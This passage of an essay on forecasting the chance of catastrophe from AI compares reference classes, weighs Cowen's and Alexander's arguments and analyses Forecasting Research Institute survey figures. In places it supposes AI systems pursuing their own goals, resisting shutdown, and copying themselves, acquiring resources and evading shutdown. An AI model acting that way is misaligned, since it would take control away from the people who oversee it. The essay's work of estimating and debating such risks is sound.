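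Whether METR's estimate is a sighting of that kind depends on how often such estimates are wrong. One method Lifland and colleagues used keeps only the runs of their August model that match METR's figure, which treats the figure as correct. But suppose METR would produce an estimate this high 70% of the time if the speed-up is real and 10% of the time if it isn't. Someone who gave the speed-up a 4% chance in August should now give it 23%, while someone who gave it 30% should now give it 75%. They disagree because they held different beliefs about AI research in August, and the number of years since 1956 has no bearing on that.

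## Whether transformative AI is outside every reference class, and what would follow

Transformative AI is usually defined by comparison with a past event, as AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Strictly speaking, everything belongs to some reference class. People who say that AI has no precedent mean that no past cases resemble it closely enough to be much use in forecasting.

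One of their reasons is that earlier inventions were tools that did nothing until someone used them, while advanced AI could pursue goals of its own. Prospect describes this view in an article about Daniel Kokotajlo, of the *AI 2027* scenario, who thinks nobody can know what such systems will want. If he is right, the history of printing and electricity is a poor guide to the dangers of AI.

Another reason is that AI could do the research that improves AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, quotes a team that could see no clear upper limit to this process. Other technologies have helped to improve themselves. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers design computer chips on computers. But people did the inventing, and their number limited how fast it went. If AI removes that limit, the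 speed of past progress may be a poor guide to the future.

### Electricity, agriculture or the rise of humans

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI has good precedents. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare it with electricity and the internet and reject the view of AI as a separate species. They distinguish new AI methods from the products companies build with them and from people's adoption of those products. They expect the large economic effects to take decades, because adoption is slow even when invention is fast.

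Economic historians have described a similar delay with electricity. Paul David argued in 1990 that American factories gained little from electric power until the 1920s, about forty years after the first central power stations opened. Owners first had to redesign factories they had laid out around a single steam engine.

This is good evidence about productivity but weaker evidence about danger. Fewer than seven years passed between the discovery of fission and the bombing of Hiroshima, whereas nuclear power took decades to supply much electricity. A technology that spreads slowly through the economy can still do great harm early on, so different questions about AI may need different reference classes.

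In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their view with Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they still think people and organisations will set the pace of change. For example, AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials take years unless someone reforms them.

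They also see a widening gap between AI's results on tasks that are easy to check and its results on open-ended ones. In one of their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. AI's solutions to Millennium problems don't contradict this, since a computer can check a proof. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed is harder to reconcile with slow, human-paced research, though the cause of the speed-up is disputed.

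History can also suggest much faster change. The economist Robin Hanson notes that the world economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every thousand years under farming, and every 15 years in the industrial era. The two transitions therefore sped up growth by factors of about 250 and 65. If AI brought a third transition of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Two transitions are far too few for a reliable forecast, but they show that a forecaster who relies on historical comparisons need not expect a moderate outcome.

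The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel on these comparisons in April and May 2026, asking where AI would stand in 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. The table shows the average probabilities the institute reports, with the remaining probability in the bottom row.

| Level of impact by 2040 | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
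|---|---|---|---|
| 10, technology of the epoch | Rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 7 or lower | Credit cards (level 7) | 30% | 34.5% |

Among people who answered the same question twice, nine months apart, the average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Experts think electricity is the most likely single match, but they give the same 35% to something at least as big as agriculture.

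A forecaster can use these figures as weights on reference classes. Suppose she thinks AI has a 0.1% chance of killing everyone unless it ranks with the rise of humans. If it does, she says 50%, because she has no idea what would happen. With the experts' 11% weight on that case, her overall forecast is 0.11 × 50% + 0.89 × 0.1%, or 5.6%. Her ignorance about the most extreme case raises her forecast by only about five and a half percentage points, because she thinks that case is unlikely.

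The scale measures the size of a technology's effects rather than their danger, so her 0.1% could be too low. An AI system with no more economic effect than electricity might still be dangerous in a new way. The ranking also stops at 2040.

### Cowen's plunge and Alexander's starship

The economist Tyler Cowen argues in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) that AI is a radical break with recent history and that society should nonetheless "take the plunge". He points out that nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had much idea what they would bring, and he thinks nobody can foresee the longer-term effects of AI either. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction.

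The history supports part of this. Nobody in 1450 could have predicted the religious wars that followed the printing press, but a careful observer could have guessed that books would become cheaper and rulers would try to control them. Broad predictions are easier than detailed ones. Extinction is a broad outcome that many different chains of events could produce, so it isn't necessarily unlikely just because each chain is. Cowen himself makes broad forecasts. He expects AI's benefits to considerably outweigh its harms, and he thinks international cooperation on it is unrealistic.

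In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander called the argument the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", meaning the mistake of expecting things to be fine because we have no idea what will happen. He then considered three ways to repair the argument.

Cowen might mean that few things have ever threatened to kill everyone, so the base rate is very low and only a strong argument should raise it. Alexander asks readers to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would be reassured by the fact that no such ship has ever killed anyone.

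The example shows that a lack of precedent doesn't make something safe, but it doesn't show that AI is like the starship. The reason to fear the ship is causal, since anyone who can build it must be far more powerful than humans. AI arrives in a series of versions that companies test and correct, so Cowen could reply that people will get more warning than the ship would give. Someone who expects AI to improve itself suddenly would deny this, and the two would then be arguing about how AI works.

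Cowen might instead mean that there are a hundred possible futures and extinction is only one of them. Alexander writes a similar list for the starship, in which the aliens may be traders, missionaries or long dead, and they kill everyone in only one entry. He objects that the entries are neither equally specific nor equally likely. Counting entries could also give the opposite answer, since someone who listed 60 ways for the aliens to kill everyone and 40 harmless visits would get a 60% chance of extinction.

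On the third reading, people should treat a danger as zero until someone proves it exists. Alexander compares this with early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, and the virus did spread that way. He is right that a lack of evidence is different from evidence of safety. But Cowen probably meant something milder. He argued in a podcast episode, announced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), that the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom to reduce an uncertain risk. Someone can demand strong reasons before the state restricts people, whatever probability they give to extinction.

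Alexander's rule that total uncertainty means 50% works as a challenge to Cowen, but it depends on dividing the future into extinction and everything else. People also know some things that bear on extinction, such as the fact that eight billion people live in almost every kind of environment. Alexander's own estimate of 33% rests on arguments that others can examine, and he was right to ask Cowen for a number supported in the same way.

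### The best version of Cowen's case

Cowen's argument is stronger without the claim that extinction is unlikely because every specific outcome is. He points out that it is easier to describe how everything could be destroyed than how a complicated society could adapt, so people who discuss the future at length tend to become pessimistic. Suppose someone would come up with a persuasive argument for doom 95% of the time if AI is going to kill everyone, and 90% of the time if it isn't. By Bayes's theorem, hearing such an argument should raise a 5% forecast of extinction to only 5.3%.

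This is a good reason not to be swayed by the mere existence of long arguments for doom. It applies much less to tests of the steps in those arguments, such as an experiment on whether AI systems resist being shut down. It is also a reason to stay near a starting forecast, but it doesn't determine what that forecast should be, so people still have to choose a reference class.

His other good argument is about the alternatives. He imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option, because the long calm is ending anyway and China will develop AI if the United States doesn't. AI could also help with other threats to humanity.

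The relevant number for deciding whether to stop AI development is the difference between two uncertain risks. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if American companies go ahead and 8% if they stop while others continue. Stopping removes two percentage points of risk, which she has to weigh against the benefits of going ahead. If she then moves both forecasts halfway to 50% because both futures are unprecedented, they become 30% and 29%. Both risks look much higher, but the reduction from stopping has shrunk to one point.

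However, her 8% is a forecast about a world without American AI, and Cowen says nobody can predict such things. He also leaves little room for options between stopping and going ahead. Companies could develop AI more slowly and spend more on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), which might bring the risk down to 5%. Cowen supports alignment research and has funded some, so he presumably thinks people can reduce the risk even though they can't predict it.

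### What forecasters said about extinction

In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained. For a catastrophe from AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%, which are proportionally somewhat closer together.

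The forecasters who gave low figures relied on base rates and on how hard it would be to kill everyone. One team thought extinction very unlikely even on the widest reading of the base rate. Others noted that two million people live in the Sahara and that isolated tribes don't depend on the rest of civilisation. They also pointed to failed predictions of human-level AI. That last argument is weaker now, because forecasts made since 2022 have mostly underestimated what AI can do.

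Those who gave higher figures argued that AI could improve itself and invent weapons nobody has thought of. Some added that a single careless developer would be enough.

After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation.

| Chance of extinction from AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
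|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

So part of the superforecasters' low estimate came from doubt that AGI would arrive in time. Later evidence has reduced that doubt. The experts on the institute's panel now give AGI roughly a 60% chance by 2065, on a looser definition that leaves out physical work. Multiplying that 60% by the superforecasters' 1% gives about 0.6%, more than twice their original figure, though allowing for the looser definition would lower it somewhat. A forecaster who raised her estimate this way would be responding to evidence about one step in the argument, and would not need to treat novelty as a separate reason.

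Nobody knows how well people can judge probabilities this small. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader pointed to a survey in which members of the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds instead of percentages. An employee of the institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but guessed that it would be weaker among the tournament's participants. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the true risks could be higher or lower than the forecasts.

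The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of all the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and many members of that movement work on preventing extinction. But the superforecasters' record comes mostly from questions that closed within two years, so it is weak evidence about who is right.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project the institute ran in April and May 2023, in which 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried group were experts recommended by the project's funder and people in effective altruism. Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction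 or a collapse lasting a million years.

The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. They also agreed that powerful AI was likely, with both giving about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100.

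The two groups started from different reference classes. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and thought AI might remain a tool or might still need people for a long list of tasks. The worried group started from what happened when a more intelligent species arrived, such as the extinction of many large mammals as humans spread across the continents. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

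Each class has an obvious weakness. The world does usually change slowly, but the panel's experts give AI a 35% chance of having at least the impact of agriculture by 2040, and the question is what happens if it does. In the other class, most species survived the arrival of humans, and none designed its successor or chose which versions of it to keep.

A forecaster who is unsure which class fits can mix the two. Suppose that the species comparison, if it is right, implies a 25% chance of catastrophe by 2100, and that the slow-change comparison implies 0.1%. A forecast of 20% then implies a weight of about 80% on the species comparison. A forecast of 0.12% implies a weight of less than a thousandth, which means being very confident that the species comparison is wrong. A sceptic who gave that comparison a 5% chance of being right would forecast about 1.3%. Some sceptics could reply that even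 a new intelligent species would need centuries to take over, so 25% is too high for this century. That is a claim about speed, which they could estimate separately.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for events that would change people's minds by 2030. The groups would move closest together if METR or a similar organisation found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a laboratory. The sceptics gave this a 1% chance and the worried group 25%. If it happened, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, to 1%. If it didn't, the worried group would become slightly less worried. On average, the groups expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between them.

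### Pulling 0.12%, 20% and 95% toward 50%

Moving the sceptics' 0.12% a tenth of the way to 50% gives 5.1%. That is more than forty times the original forecast, a far bigger change than the sceptics would make after learning that AI could copy itself and escape shutdown. The same adjustment raises a 20% forecast of catastrophe to 23% and lowers a 95% forecast to 90.5%.

The table shows the results if each person moves halfway instead. The two-outcome column uses the yes-or-no question. The last two use lists of ten and a hundred possible futures, and in each list only one future is a catastrophe caused by AI.

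| Original forecast | Two outcomes (target 50%) | Ten outcomes (target 10%) | A hundred outcomes (target 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 25.1% | 5.1% | 0.56% |
| 20% | 35% | 15% | 10.5% |
| 95% | 72.5% | 52.5% | 48% |

With two outcomes, a person at 20% becomes more worried, but with ten or a hundred she becomes less worried, though she has learned nothing about AI in either case. If she expanded the list so that 60 of the hundred futures were different kinds of AI catastrophe, the target would be 60% and her forecast would rise to 40%. Alexander's yes-or-no question and the hundred futures he thinks Cowen may have in mind are two ways of dividing up the possibilities, given the same lack of knowledge.

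The two-outcome version almost erases the disagreement between the groups. After eight weeks of debate, the worried group's forecast was still about 170 times the sceptics', and the formula reduces that ratio to 1.4. For the sceptics, the halfway move improves the expected Brier score only if the true chance is above 12.6%, which nobody who finds 0.12% reasonable would accept. The person at 95% has more to gain, because her expected score improves if the true chance is below about 84%. Near-certainty about an event nobody has ever observed is hard to justify, but the worried group's arguments or the sceptics' base rates would give her a better target than 50%.

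Pulling each risk toward 50% separately causes another problem. The tournament's superforecasters gave extinction by 2100 a chance of 0.38% from AI, 0.074% from nuclear war, 0.01% from engineered diseases, 0.0018% from natural diseases and 0.0043% from other natural causes. Moving each of these a tenth of the way to 50% puts all five above 5%, for a total of about 25%. They gave extinction from any cause a 1% chance, which the same move raises to only 5.9%. A forecaster who applied the rule to every unprecedented disaster would therefore give these five causes a combined chance about four times the chance of extinction from any cause.

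### Acting on a small probability

The sceptics in the 2023 project did not think that a low forecast means doing nothing, a belief that makes many people want to raise low forecasts. One of them said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought the policy response to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should be the same as to a 25% chance.

Hadshar reports a similar result from the 2022 tournament. When asked how they would spend an extra $10,000 on reducing threats to humanity, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, despite their very different forecasts. The superforecasters may have thought that AI was underfunded, since they ended up giving more to nuclear risk than to AI when dividing $50 billion from scratch.

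A 0.12% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 9.6 million lives. That is enough to justify a lot of safety research and testing. If the forecaster raises the probability to 5.1% because the stakes are high and then multiplies it by eight billion, she counts the stakes twice and gets an expected loss of more than 400 million lives.

The probability of catastrophe matters most for measures with large downsides. Suppose that halting AI development for a decade would cut the risk of catastrophe by a quarter, but that the lost medicines and weaker defences against other threats would do as much harm as adding one percentage point to the risk. The halt is worthwhile only if the risk is above 4%. Someone who puts the risk at 20% should support the halt and a sceptic who puts it at 0.12% should oppose it, although both could support safety testing. If the sceptic moved her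 forecast a tenth of the way to 50% because AI is unprecedented, it would rise to 5.1% and she would support the halt, without having found any fault in her reasons for opposing it.
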